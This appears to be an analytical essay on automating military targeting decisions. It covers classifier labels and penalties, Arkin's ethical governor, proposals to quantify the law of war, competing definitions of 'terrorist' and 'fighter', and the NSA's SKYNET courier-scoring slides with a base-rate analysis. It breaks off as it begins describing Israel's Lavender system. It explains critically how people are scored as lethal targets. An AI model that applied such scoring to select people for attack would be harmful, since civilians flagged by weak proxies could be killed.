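Many human judgements go into the labels a classifier learns from. Whoever labels the photographs has to decide whether a man counts as armed if he is carrying a rifle case, or if his rifle is lying a metre away. "Fighter" is harder to label, because membership of an armed group is often invisible in a photograph. The label then records what an analyst believed, and the classifier learns to reproduce that belief, along with any habit of counting unidentified dead men as fighters.

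Others go into the training objective, the formula that sets how heavily each mistake is penalised during training. Suppose a program is trained on 1,000 photographs of armed men in uniform, of whom 990 are soldiers and 10 are medics. A program that calls everyone a soldier is right 99 per cent of the time. If every mistake adds one penalty point, its total is only 10, so training may do little to improve it. If engineers raise the penalty for mistaking a medic for a soldier to 100 points and leave the other at one, the same program gets 1,000. A program that calls everyone a medic would get 990, which is slightly better, but it would never find a target. Setting these penalties involves judging how many missed soldiers a medic's life is worth, and an engineer may have made that judgement while trying to get the training to work.

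A classifier usually produces a score, so somebody must still separately set the threshold for permitting an attack. The exceptions and the default usually remain ordinary code around the classifier.

A rule is harder to check when it is contained in a trained program instead of written down, a drawback that Dreyfus's argument doesn't address. A lawyer who reads "attack armed men in enemy uniform" can see before the drone takes off that the rule wrongly covers armed medics. Somebody can find the same fault in a classifier only by testing it on photographs of armed medics, which requires thinking of medics first.

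### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the fullest early attempt to write the laws of war into a weapon, with funding from the US Army Research Office. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a working prototype in a computer simulation. Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, published the same year, covers the larger design.

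The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that controls the robot and the robot's weapons. It can permit an attack only while military necessity exists and somebody has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it. Whenever the control software proposes an attack, the governor checks the proposal in stages:

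1. Perception software reports what each target is and how certain the identification is. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it may move to get a better view.
2. The governor converts sensor readings, maps and mission orders into statements that are either true or false, such as "target is in proximity to a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. A single violation blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
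4. It looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one the robot doesn't fire, even if nothing prohibits the attack.
5. It searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that violates no prohibition and keeps the expected harm within a set limit.

That limit depends on a score for military necessity, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 permits no collateral damage, 2 permits low, 3 and 4 permit medium, and 5 permits high. The robot may fire only when the certainty of identification λ is at least the threshold τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected harm *h* is at most *H*(*n*), the most harm allowed at necessity *n*. Arkin and colleagues describe their limits as purely hypothetical.

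The prohibitions drawn from the law of war are in a long-term store, which people can change only with special permission from two key-holders. The rules of engagement for a particular mission are in a short-term store. Each prohibition also has a plain-language description, so the operator can find out why the governor blocked an attack.

Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The translation from law to code has changed the rule, even if the result here seems humane. The text attached to the prohibition forbids attacks on cultural property, but the code forbids attacks on any target near such property. That could protect a rocket crew beside a museum wall even if the coalition could hit the crew without damaging the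 museum. Somebody also has to choose what distance counts as near.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor finds a release position from which a 500-pound bomb would destroy the convoy and spare both buildings but probably kill whoever is in the taxi, and it permits the attack. Arkin and colleagues call the military necessity of targets in this area "relatively low" when they introduce the scenarios and "moderate" when they explain the taxi, so even the governor's designers had trouble scoring this crucial factor consistently.

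The search procedure is also flawed because it can stop before considering a smaller weapon that might spare the taxi. It starts with the most effective weapon, looks for that weapon's least harmful release position, and stops if the expected harm is within the limit. A commander might still choose the bomb, since in the prototype's invented figures it has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a small convoy, against 20 per cent for a Hellfire missile. But the duty to take precautions requires the commander at least to consider the missile.

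All five decisions behind "attack armed men" appear in this design, but the governor makes none of them. It receives the category and the certainty from perception software, the threshold from mission planners, the exceptions from lawyers and programmers, and the necessity score from someone who has already judged how much the target matters. If the perception software labels the farmer a fighter with 95 per cent certainty, the governor cannot independently detect the mistake.

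Critics focused on this dependence. The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued that robots lacked the sensors to tell civilians from fighters, and that the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. Arkin and colleagues had openly assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately, and left the method for combining evidence to later work. Few people doubted that a computer could follow such rules once it had the right inputs, and the Arkin prototype shows that it can.

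Arkin answered that a robot need not be perfect, only better than human soldiers, some of whom commit war crimes out of fear or anger. A robot has no life to protect, so it can accept more risk to itself and wait until it is surer of its target. That is a good argument for holding fire, at least where delay doesn't endanger anyone else. Showing that a robot would perform better overall would require a reliable human error rate, which nobody has, and a robot tested outside a simulation. Arkin told Hyman, a science journalist, that he didn't know whether the US Defense Department would use the architecture, because researchers hand in their projects and hear little or nothing back.

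### Law for machines to read

Later writers have tried to make more of the law usable by software. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) describes a computational model of proportionality by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues. The model breaks military advantage into parts, such as ground gained and disruption of enemy activity, and assigns numerical weights and probabilities to these parts and to the expected civilian harm. This gives a finer measure than the governor's five-point scale, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

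*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public registry that ties every AI agent to a legally responsible person. It is the most ambitious recent proposal, and it covers AI agents in general, including autonomous weapons. Each agent would carry a "smart legal instrument", a legal document linked to code that software evaluates whenever the agent acts. The instrument would apply the law in force at that moment, and somebody could revoke the agent's authority.

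Arkin's design likewise required someone to assume responsibility before the robot could fire, but its stored law could change only with the permission of the two key-holders. Blycha and colleagues also separate clauses that a program can check mechanically from clauses it has to interpret. A program can easily check "Do not leave the mission area", but "avoid excessive harm" remains as hard to apply as before. They propose an architecture but report no results, and they list empirical validation among the open questions.

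### Will software change the law itself?

Vestner, a Swiss legal scholar, argues that AI systems will change the law of targeting as well as having to fit it. The law is full of indeterminate terms, but AI systems need precise parameters, so armed forces that use AI will have to specify and quantify those terms. He calls the change in procedure "mechanisation" and the resulting change in the law "objectivisation". He expects fixed levels of statistical certainty to replace the standard of the reasonable commander.

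| Legal term | Present approach | Version Vestner expects or offers as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about a target | The commander's reasonable view | A set certainty, for instance 80 per cent, and never below 50 |
| Direct participation in hostilities | Conduct and its apparent purpose | A match with a predefined pattern of behaviour |
| Too wounded or sick to fight | Common sense and good faith | Observable behaviour, with intent ignored or inferred from it |
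| Feasible precaution | What circumstances allow | Not feasible if its chance of success is under, say, 20 per cent and it conflicts sharply with military needs |
| Excessive harm | A good-faith weighing | Numerical weights and probabilities |

Some writers expect a separate body of targeting law for computers. Vestner thinks it more likely that the new definitions will spread to human decisions, because an army finds it simpler to use one set of concepts throughout. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025), the final version of his chapter, makes the same argument. Human Rights Watch and others, however, have argued that nobody can quantify these rules and that people must therefore keep making the decisions.

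Vestner is surely right that numbers have begun to enter the process. American forces already use software that estimates how many civilians an attack may kill. But that estimate doesn't establish how many deaths would be excessive, and the Defense Department's 2023 manual on the law of war warns that judging proportionality often means comparing unlike things. Vestner's evidence is mostly tools that could support numerical tests, and he cites no state that has legally defined "no doubt" as 80 per cent certainty.

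Some of these changes are also less objective than the term "objectivisation" suggests. A threshold of 80 per cent is easy to check, but choosing it over 70 or 95 is as much a judgement as any a commander makes. The floor of 50 per cent is hard to reconcile with the treaty's presumption of civilian status, since an attacker who is 51 per cent sure of a target would ordinarily admit to some doubt. And a test that ignores intent can give a definite answer about a wounded man crawling towards a rifle because it leaves out what a soldier would most want to know, which is whether he is reaching for the rifle or for the water bottle beside it.

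The premise that AI needs precise parameters is truer of Arkin's governor than of a trained classifier. An army could train a program on its officers' past decisions and use it without ever agreeing on what "doubt" means. That would make its procedure more mechanical without making the law any clearer. Even where armies choose numbers, their practice affects how a treaty is interpreted mainly when it shows that the parties agree. Vestner concedes that states may prefer to keep the law indeterminate because it leaves them room to manoeuvre. If they also keep their thresholds secret, one army may attack at 60 per cent certainty and its ally at 95, with both claiming to apply the same rule.

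## Who counts as a terrorist, a fighter or a civilian

Two armies could agree to attack only people they were 95 per cent sure were legitimate targets and still attack different people. An army looking for "terrorists" might list a man who sends money to an armed group, while an army looking for "fighters" might not. The threshold means nothing until somebody defines the category, and governments have never agreed on how to define "terrorist".

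### Forty years of definitions

In the 1980s the terrorism researcher Alex Schmid sent a questionnaire to 200 experts and analysed the 109 replies. The most common element in their definitions of terrorism was violence or force, which appeared in 83.5 per cent, followed by political motives in 65 per cent. In 2023 Schmid reviewed more than 100 definitions. *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis*, by the philosopher Yee (2025), says this review suggests that the definitions share at most one element, violence.

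After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council obliged states to make terrorist acts a crime but gave no definition, as NYU Law's *Defining Terrorism in International Law* explains. National definitions still differ widely. Yee mentions a 2014 Saudi law that classed anyone who called for atheist thought as a terrorist.

Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić (2026), in *Defining Terrorism*, see more agreement. They searched 470 definitions for 33 elements and found violence or force in 78.1 per cent, political aims in 70.0 per cent and fear or terror in 51.5 per cent. The same three elements were the most common in Schmid's earlier set of 109 definitions. They conclude that the concept has a stable core and that politics, more than confusion, has prevented a common definition. Some of this stability arises because the 470 definitions include Schmid's 109, but the pattern is probably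 real.

A core like this is still not enough to sort people into terrorists, fighters and civilians. Only 25.5 per cent of the definitions mention civilian victims, and Lucić and colleagues leave them out of their own composite definition because terrorists also attack police and soldiers. On that definition, organised rebels who ambush soldiers to frighten a government are terrorists, which many people who accept the core would deny.

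Officials also need a definition that gives them grounds for charging someone, while scholars may want one that helps explain why the violence happens. A survey showed US state agencies eight definitions without saying who had written them, and more than 80 per cent of respondents favoured the FBI's, while 11 per cent favoured Schmid's. Lucić and colleagues found that official definitions mention coercion about twice as often as academic ones (45.5 against 21.7 per cent) and hardly ever describe terrorism as a tactic or strategy.

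### Five cases under two definitions

The Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks since 1970 that the University of Maryland maintains, supplies data for many programs that predict attacks. According to the Global Terrorism Database's *Data Collection Methodology*, the company that first collected the data looked for illegal force, threatened or actual, by a non-state actor pursuing a political, economic, religious or social goal "through fear, coercion, or intimidation". Coders now require an intentional act or threat of violence by a non-state actor that meets at least two of three criteria:

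- It aims at a political, economic, religious or social goal.
- There is evidence of an intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims.
- It falls outside the law of war.

The US federal definition of international terrorism is in section 2331 of GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It has three parts, and an activity must meet all of them:

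- It involves violence or danger to human life, and is a crime under American law or would be one if it happened in the United States.
- It appears to aim at intimidating or coercing a civilian population, influencing government policy by intimidation or coercion, or affecting a government's conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.
- It takes place mainly outside the United States or crosses national borders.

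Five hypothetical people all live outside the United States. An intelligence officer poisons an exiled journalist to frighten other exiles. A businessman sends money to a group that bombs markets. A doctor offers to treat the group's wounded but never gets the chance. A man tries to make ricin from castor beans in his kitchen but produces nothing poisonous. An insurgent ambushes army convoys but never harms civilians.

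| Person | Database | US statute | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| State assassin | No | Yes, on its wording | Only the database requires a non-state actor |
| Financier | No | Disputed | Whether a payment is dangerous to human life |
| Would-be medic | No | Probably not | Whether offering treatment is dangerous to human life |
| Incompetent plotter | No, unless he threatens someone | Doubtful | Whether a hopeless attempt is dangerous to human life |
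| Insurgent who attacks only soldiers | Sometimes | Probably | Whom he means to intimidate or coerce |

American appeals courts have differed over whether financing a terrorist group is itself terrorism. In 2008 one court compared donating to Hamas with giving a loaded gun to a child. In 2018 another held that providing routine banking services to such a group doesn't automatically count as terrorism.

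The medic falls outside both definitions, but Yee reports that the United States has arrested people as terrorists for intending to give medical aid to members of al-Qaeda. It can do this because the same chapter of the statute makes supporting terrorists a separate offence.

Yee's real example of the plotter is Kamel Bourgass, whom a British court convicted over a ricin plot. Yee calls him demonstrably incompetent. He was incompetent as a poisoner, but he also stabbed a police officer to death while resisting arrest, so a system that dismissed him as harmless would have made a serious mistake.

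The insurgent is harder to classify. His attacks have a political goal, but killing enemy soldiers in a civil war doesn't in itself breach the law of war, so the database's coders have to decide whether he meant to intimidate anyone or send a message. An ambush he films for the internet would count, while an identical one to capture ammunition might not. Under the statute, both probably count if he hopes to force a change of policy. However, the same chapter bars damages claims for acts of war, which include acts in a conflict between "military forces of any origin". Since 2018, a group that the Secretary of State has designated a foreign terrorist organisation can't be a military force for this purpose. Whether a victim's family can sue may therefore depend on whether the insurgent's group has been designated, rather than on anything he did.

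Congress also made prosecution depend on a person's judgement. The government can prosecute someone under this chapter for killing an American abroad only if the Attorney General or a senior deputy certifies in writing that, in that official's judgement, the killer meant to coerce, intimidate or retaliate against a government or a civilian population.

Both definitions cover acts rather than people. Anyone who wants a program to pick out terrorists therefore has to add a rule for who counts as one. That rule has to settle whether a single attack is enough, whether helpers count, and when a person stops counting as a terrorist. The law of war has had to deal with the same problem for fighters.

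### What the law of war asks instead

A person's status as a lawful target in war depends on whether they belong to a state's armed forces or an organised armed group, or are a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers are lawful targets even if they have never terrorised anybody, and being a terrorist isn't enough by itself to make someone a lawful target.

The treaties don't define direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, discussed it at five meetings with 40 to 50 experts each between 2003 and 2008. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, sets out the position that the organisation adopted. It doesn't bind states, and some of the experts disagreed with parts of it. An act must pass three tests:

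1. **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm the military operations or capacity of one side, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
2. **Direct causation.** The act would cause that harm in a single step, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that would.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The design of the act is to support one side in the conflict and damage the other. Bank robbers who shoot at soldiers while escaping fail this test.

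Suppose the rockets in the warehouse near the port belonged to a rebel group instead of a state's army. A driver who carries rockets from the warehouse to a launcher that is about to fire them takes a direct part in hostilities. A driver who brings parts from a distant factory doesn't, because other people still have to assemble and fire the rockets. The coalition may attack his lorry, but it has to treat his death as civilian harm. On Melzer's account, a driver who doesn't know that a bomb is hidden in his lorry also keeps his protection. The three lorries may look the same from a drone.

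Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose protection only for the duration of the act, which includes preparing for it and travelling there and back. This makes it hard to classify someone who farms by day and fights at night. Melzer argues that a person whose lasting role in an armed group is to take a direct part in hostilities has a "continuous combat function". Such a person is no longer a civilian, and the enemy may attack him even in his sleep. Every Casualty's *Combatant status*, written for people who record war deaths, compares this role with serving in a national army. A farmer who only joins an occasional raid has no such role, so he regains protection when he gets home.

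A rebel group's cooks, recruiters and financiers normally have no combat function, so they remain civilians, but a cook in a state's army is a lawful target because he is formally a member. American lawyers and others have objected that this difference favours rebels. One answer is that armies train and arm their cooks to fight when necessary.

*Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts this position with the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war, which calls for weighing the circumstances as a whole rather than applying a fixed three-part test. The manual also allows attacks on anyone who is formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group, whether or not that person's own job is to fight.

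| Person | ICRC guidance | US manual |
|---|---|---|
| Driver taking rockets to a launcher | Target during the trip | Target during the trip, and at other times if he is part of the group |
| Man who assembles roadside bombs in a workshop | Usually a civilian | Target if he works close to where or when the group will use them, or is part of the group |
| Full-time cook for the group | Civilian | Target if he is part of the group |
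| Farmer who keeps joining raids | Target from setting out to returning, unless he has a continuous combat function | Target between raids too, until he has stopped for good |

The ICRC position protects more people, but it requires an attacker to find out what a person does in the group. Membership is easier to infer. The American manual's signs of membership include taking orders from the group, using buildings that the group closes to outsiders, and travelling with its members in remote places. Sensors and phone records can pick up these signs, but a member's cousin who accepts a lift home in a remote area would also show one of them.

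### Counting men as fighters by default

Armed forces have to classify the people they kill even when nobody can find out what role those people had. In May 2012 the New York Times reported, citing several Obama administration officials, that the US government in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. Counterterrorism officials called this simple logic, arguing that people near a senior al-Qaeda figure were probably up to no good. Some officials outside the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) complained to the White House, and one called the resulting estimates of civilian deaths deceptive.

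A year later the White House denied that it regarded all military-age males near a target as combatants. The practice may have changed by then, or the government may have counted the dead that way without a written rule. Sarah Shoker, whom Yee cites, concludes that before 2012 the government routinely left men and boys out of its count of civilian deaths.

Documents that the Intercept published in 2015 describe a similar practice in Afghanistan. In little more than a year, American strikes in an operation called Haymaker killed over 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets. Yee puts the unintended share at 90 per cent for the whole operation, but in the original reporting that figure covers one five-month period. The Intercept's source said the military labelled the unintended dead as enemies killed in action unless evidence emerged to the contrary. Some of them may well have been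 fighters, since fighters often travel together, but the label doesn't show how many.

Officials could use one rule to count the dead and another to choose whom to attack. But the counting rule can also affect targeting if engineers train a program on the records it produces. Suppose strikes kill 300 people: 100 intended targets, all of them fighters; 120 other men, half of them fighters; and 80 women and children, none of whom fought. The strikes have killed 140 civilians, but the records show 80 because they count every man as a fighter. A program trained on those records learns to classify every man near a target as a fighter. When the engineers check it against the records, its answers match all 300, although it is wrong about 60 of the men. More records of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake.

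### Yee's case against "terrorist" as a machine category

Problems like these lead Yee to reject "terrorist" as a general category for machine learning. He treats terrorism as a construct, something researchers infer from what they observe, as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers. He criticises it on three grounds: construct legitimacy, criterion validity and construct validity. Stone (2019) explains in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* that legitimacy needs separate treatment because it is a property of the construct itself, whereas construct validity is a property of a way of measuring it. For example, a thermometer can be faulty even though temperature is a legitimate construct.

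On **construct legitimacy**, Yee reasons as follows:

1. A construct is legitimate for this purpose only if its meaning is clear and stable enough and the people with a stake in it sufficiently agree on how to apply it.
2. Whether an act is terrorism depends partly on the observer's values, such as whether the cause is legitimate, the violence serious enough or the victims innocent. People can agree on a man's height whatever they think of him.
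3. Data alone therefore can't show that someone is a terrorist. Engineers have to supply value judgements, either as explicit settings or through the labels.
4. The people with a stake in those judgements disagree about them, and they include people who live where the drones fly.
5. In most uses, then, the construct isn't legitimate, and a program will reproduce the values of whoever labelled its data.

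Step 2 is convincing, and the state assassin illustrates it. Yee adds that in the Democratic Republic of Congo, state forces killed civilians in nearly twice as many incidents as non-state groups did, so a model that ignores states would give a very different picture of the country. Step 1 is demanding, however. Calling a killing murder also involves value judgements, for instance about self-defence, and courts apply the term without requiring everyone to agree. But courts work in public, under a law that people can contest. A secret targeting program lacks those safeguards, which seems a better reason to reject the category there than disagreement alone.

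**Criterion validity** requires a measure's results to agree with those of measures researchers already accept. Yee argues that the results of terrorism models don't agree even when the models use the same definition and similar data. One group claimed 95 per cent accuracy in predicting the weapon used in attacks in India, Pakistan and Afghanistan. Another model, which predicted where attacks would happen in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, had a false-positive rate as high as 21 per cent. He also notes that nearly half the attacks in the Global Terrorism Database from 2002 to 2019 have unknown perpetrators, so nobody can tell whether the known perpetrators are typical.

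The comparison of the two models is weak because they predict different things, a weapon and a place, and because accuracy and false-positive rates are different measures. Both results could be correct. Neither model identifies people. The missing perpetrators are a more serious problem, because a program can learn only from identified attackers, who may be more careless than the rest.

A measure has **construct validity** if it reliably tracks what its designers intended. Yee's main premise here is that the meaning of "terrorist" changes, while a trained model keeps applying the meaning in its old labels. In the 1790s the word referred to violence by the French revolutionary government, so a program that learned it from those cases would miss most of today's terrorists. When a model's predictions fail, its users may not be able to tell whether the model is bad or the concept has changed.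 Allies who share data but use different definitions have a similar problem.

The stable core that Lucić and colleagues found suggests that the general idea changes more slowly than this, but its application can still change in months. The United States once offered a $10 million reward for information about Ahmed al-Sharaa, the leader of a Syrian group on its terrorist list. He became Syria's president in January 2025, and that July the United States took his group off the list, although the records of what he had done had not changed.

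Yee concludes that machine-learning systems should at most be used to identify, for example by face or voice, particular people whom officials have already judged to be terrorists. In Yee's view, they should not be used to find unknown terrorists or forecast attacks. Recognising a known individual such as Osama bin Laden doesn't require a general theory of terrorism. Even for this narrower task Yee is cautious, because an American tool for tracking known individuals and groups in Iraq and Afghanistan was at best 70 per cent accurate.

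His proposal leaves the contested judgement with the people who compile the list, who can at least explain an entry and correct it. It would still need proxies, such as a phone, to identify the people listed. The Intercept's source described analysts who learned months or years later that a phone they had been tracking belonged to the target's mother. The proposal also suits the pursuit of a few wanted people better than a war, where soldiers may lawfully attack enemy troops without knowing their names.

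### Whether a narrower definition helps

One reply to Yee, who accepts that narrower uses can be legitimate, is to drop the word "terrorist" and describe what a person is doing. The coalition might tell its program to find "anyone loading or firing a rocket launcher". This definition does well on all three of Yee's counts. There is little dispute about values, because the ICRC and the US Defense Department would both treat that as taking part in hostilities. Engineers could run two programs on the same footage and compare the results, and troops might later capture the launcher. Loading a rocket will also mean the same thing next year.

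A program can do well at identifying people who are handling launchers because that definition covers so little. Suppose a coalition is fighting a rebel group with 200 fighters, ten of whom handle launchers on a given day. A perfect program would find those ten but miss the commander who chose the target, the spotter watching the port and the off-duty crews, all of whom the law may allow the coalition to attack. To include them, the coalition would have to widen the definition from an act to a role, such as "anyone whose continuing function is to take part in attacks".

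Most of the difficulties then return. No single image shows a role, so analysts have to infer it from weeks of tracking where people go, whom they call and whom they spend time with, and the cook spends time with much the same people as the launcher crews do. Someone also has to choose between the ICRC and American positions on the cook, which footage cannot settle. Describing functions therefore answers Yee when the function is an act that a camera can see, but not when it is a position in an organisation.

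A program could also report what people do and leave an officer to decide what role they have. It might report that a man had visited a launcher on four of the last ten nights, without labelling him a fighter. The officer would still have to decide whether the man belonged to the crew or brought them food, and might not bother if the program listed many people. Two systems instead score people on how likely they are to have a particular role. SKYNET, an American program, searched phone records in Pakistan for likely couriers, and Lavender is an Israeli system for picking out suspected members of Hamas.

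## Scoring people as targets and deciding how sure is sure enough

To score a population, engineers need examples of the people they are looking for. An army usually has a few, such as fighters it has captured, but it seldom has a list of people it has confirmed to be civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a technique that makes do without one, "positive unlabeled learning", in its account of Israel's digital targeting tools. It works roughly like this:

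1. Engineers collect the same facts about everyone, such as how often a person's phone moves and how many calls it receives. Each kind of fact is a *feature*.
2. They label the few known members as positive cases and leave everyone else unlabelled.
3. A training procedure looks for combinations of features that are common among the known members and rare among the rest. The simplest version treats everyone unlabelled as a non-member, although some are members nobody has found yet.
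4. The trained program gives everyone a score for how closely they resemble the known members.
5. Somebody sets a threshold, and the program flags everyone who scores above it.

The score measures resemblance, so a score of 80 out of 100 means an 80 per cent chance of membership only if somebody has followed up people with that score and found that four in five were members. Human Rights Watch thinks the method relies heavily on guesswork in a large population, because nobody has confirmed most of the data. Armed forces rarely publish tests of how often these guesses are wrong, but a leak revealed the results for one American system.

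### Seven courier phones and 55 million others

Al-Qaeda's leaders avoided telephones and sent messages by hand, and American intelligence found Osama bin Laden in 2011 by following one of his couriers. SKYNET was an attempt by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, to find more couriers. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from June 2012 that The Intercept later published, describes how the agency's analysts searched for them.

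The analysts started with seven phones that they attributed to al-Qaeda couriers, counting each pair of a phone number and a SIM-card number as one phone. They compared these with about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They used metadata, which records when, where and with whom a phone communicates but not what anyone says. They described each phone by 80 features, and the courier phones moved around more than most.

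In their first attempt, the analysts averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by its distance from that average. This worked badly, because a threshold loose enough to find half the couriers also flagged 20 per cent of ordinary phones.

The analysts did much better with a *random forest*. This method builds many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than 40 masts in a month. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, and a phone scores higher the more trees classify it as a courier's. To test the method, the analysts trained it on six of the seven courier phones and 100,000 random ones, then used it to score the seventh. They repeated this, leaving out each courier phone in turn.

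To find more examples, they then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The results improved again.

| Method | Ordinary phones flagged when half the couriers are found | Phones already under surveillance in the top 100 | In the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | Not given | Not given |
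| The same, outgoing features only | 43% | Not given | Not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest with added examples | 0.008% | 6 | 21 |

The NSA analysts took the 21 phones as a sign that they were "on the right track", which is reasonable, since chance alone would have produced fewer than one. But the agency may monitor a phone for many reasons, so the figure doesn't show that 21 of the top 500 belonged to couriers. The analysts knew less about the other 479 phones.

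The percentages are based on very few phones. Finding half of seven couriers means finding three or four, and four out of seven is consistent with a true success rate of about 18 to 90 per cent. The lower false-alarm rate, 0.008 per cent, amounts to eight phones in a test set of 100,000. The search for added examples was also partly circular, because the analysts chose phones with interesting travel patterns and then trained a program to detect travel patterns.

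Patrick Ball, a data scientist who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were too few known cases to train and test a model. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), he added that the assessment would be worthless if the analysts had trained and tested the model on the same records. They avoided this for the couriers by leaving each one out of the training data when testing the model on that courier. The slides don't show whether the 100,000 ordinary phones used in training were also used in the test. If they were, the false-alarm rates are probably too low.

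### Why a small error rate can produce a bad list

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, most of the people the program flags may not be couriers. The proportion depends on the base rate, the share of the 55 million phones that really belong to couriers. The NSA analysts gave no figure for that, so suppose there were 2,000 couriers. The program would find half of them, or 1,000. It would also flag 0.18 per cent of the other 54,998,000 phones, or about 99,000. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated the same number of false positives. About one in a hundred of the 100,000 people on the list would be a courier.

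In general, if *h* is the share of couriers the program finds, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the chance that a flagged person is a courier is

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With the lower false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent, the same 1,000 couriers share the list with about 4,400 other people, so nearly one in five is correct. The assumed number of couriers matters as much as the program does:

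| Couriers among 55 million phones | Share of the list that is correct at 0.18% | At 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 19% |
| 20,000 | 9% | 69% |

False positives outnumber the real couriers on SKYNET's list because the base rate, the share of Pakistanis who are couriers, is low. Yee mistakenly calls it high. If a tenth of all Pakistanis had been couriers, even the cruder version of the random forest would have been correct for 97 per cent of the people it flagged.

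Assuming again that there are 2,000 couriers, nine out of ten flagged people would be couriers only if the program wrongly flagged no more than 111 people in the whole country. That is a false alarm rate of 0.0002 per cent, about one-fortieth of the best rate the analysts reported. Raising the threshold would bring the program closer to that rate, but it would then find fewer couriers.

The program could still have been useful. An analyst who picked phones at random would expect to examine 27,500 before finding one courier, so a list with one courier in every hundred names, or in every five, would save a lot of work. The analyst could then look into each name and discard most of them, but the same list would be a terrible basis for deciding whom to kill.

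### Signature strikes and the missing link to SKYNET

*The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, a 2016 article in the technology magazine Ars Technica, quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, as saying in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark is good evidence that phone records contributed to American strikes, but it isn't evidence about SKYNET, which may have been one experiment among many.

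Another reason to doubt the article's claim is that a courier may lead an intelligence agency to somebody else, so killing everyone who looked like one would have thrown away leads. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says it is much more likely that officers used such analysis as one source among several. Anwar and Klonowska (2025), in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*, write that some people on the SKYNET list faced drone attacks. They base this mainly on the leaked slides and on a lawsuit by Ahmad Zaidan, whose phone NSA analysts singled out as the highest-scoring one that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore.

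Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and had interviewed bin Laden. The slide about him identifies his employer but also calls him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. SKYNET succeeded in finding someone who travelled like a courier, because reporters who cover militants do. But none of its features could distinguish al-Qaeda's couriers from journalists who interviewed its members. In 2018 an American judge dismissed Zaidan's claims because he had not plausibly shown that appearing in the slides had put him on a kill list. No public evidence connects any particular strike to SKYNET.

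American forces did, however, kill people because of how they behaved, without knowing their names. These attacks are called *signature strikes*, and the CIA began carrying them out in Pakistan in 2008. The "signature" was a pattern of behaviour that officials associated with militants, such as armed men gathering at a compound or loading explosives into a lorry. In 2012, officials who disliked the practice joked to the New York Times that the CIA would mistake three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp. They said that men loading fertiliser might be bomb-makers or farmers.

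Signature strikes have a base-rate problem even when no computer is involved. On 17 March 2011 a drone attacked a large gathering of men, some of them armed, at Datta Khel in north-west Pakistan and killed about 40. American officials maintained that the dead were militants, but local people said most were elders and traders who had met to settle a dispute over a mine. Four Taliban members were reportedly there too. In a region where many men own rifles and tribes settle disputes in open-air councils, a gathering of armed men is weak evidence of a military meeting.

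It is less clear how much software contributed to these strikes. The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms* argues that a human "almost certainly" carried out a strike in Yemen on a program's recommendation, but it infers this from the American reliance on intercepted signals there. Signature strikes had not ended when *Deadly Algorithms*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, called them "recently terminated". In January 2015 the CIA attacked an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan without knowing who was inside, and killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto.

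### Lavender

The best-known claim that an army has used scores to choose people to kill concerns Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the system. This is what they said:

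- **Inputs.** The program analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
- **Labels.** It learned from the data of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said that they had used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry.
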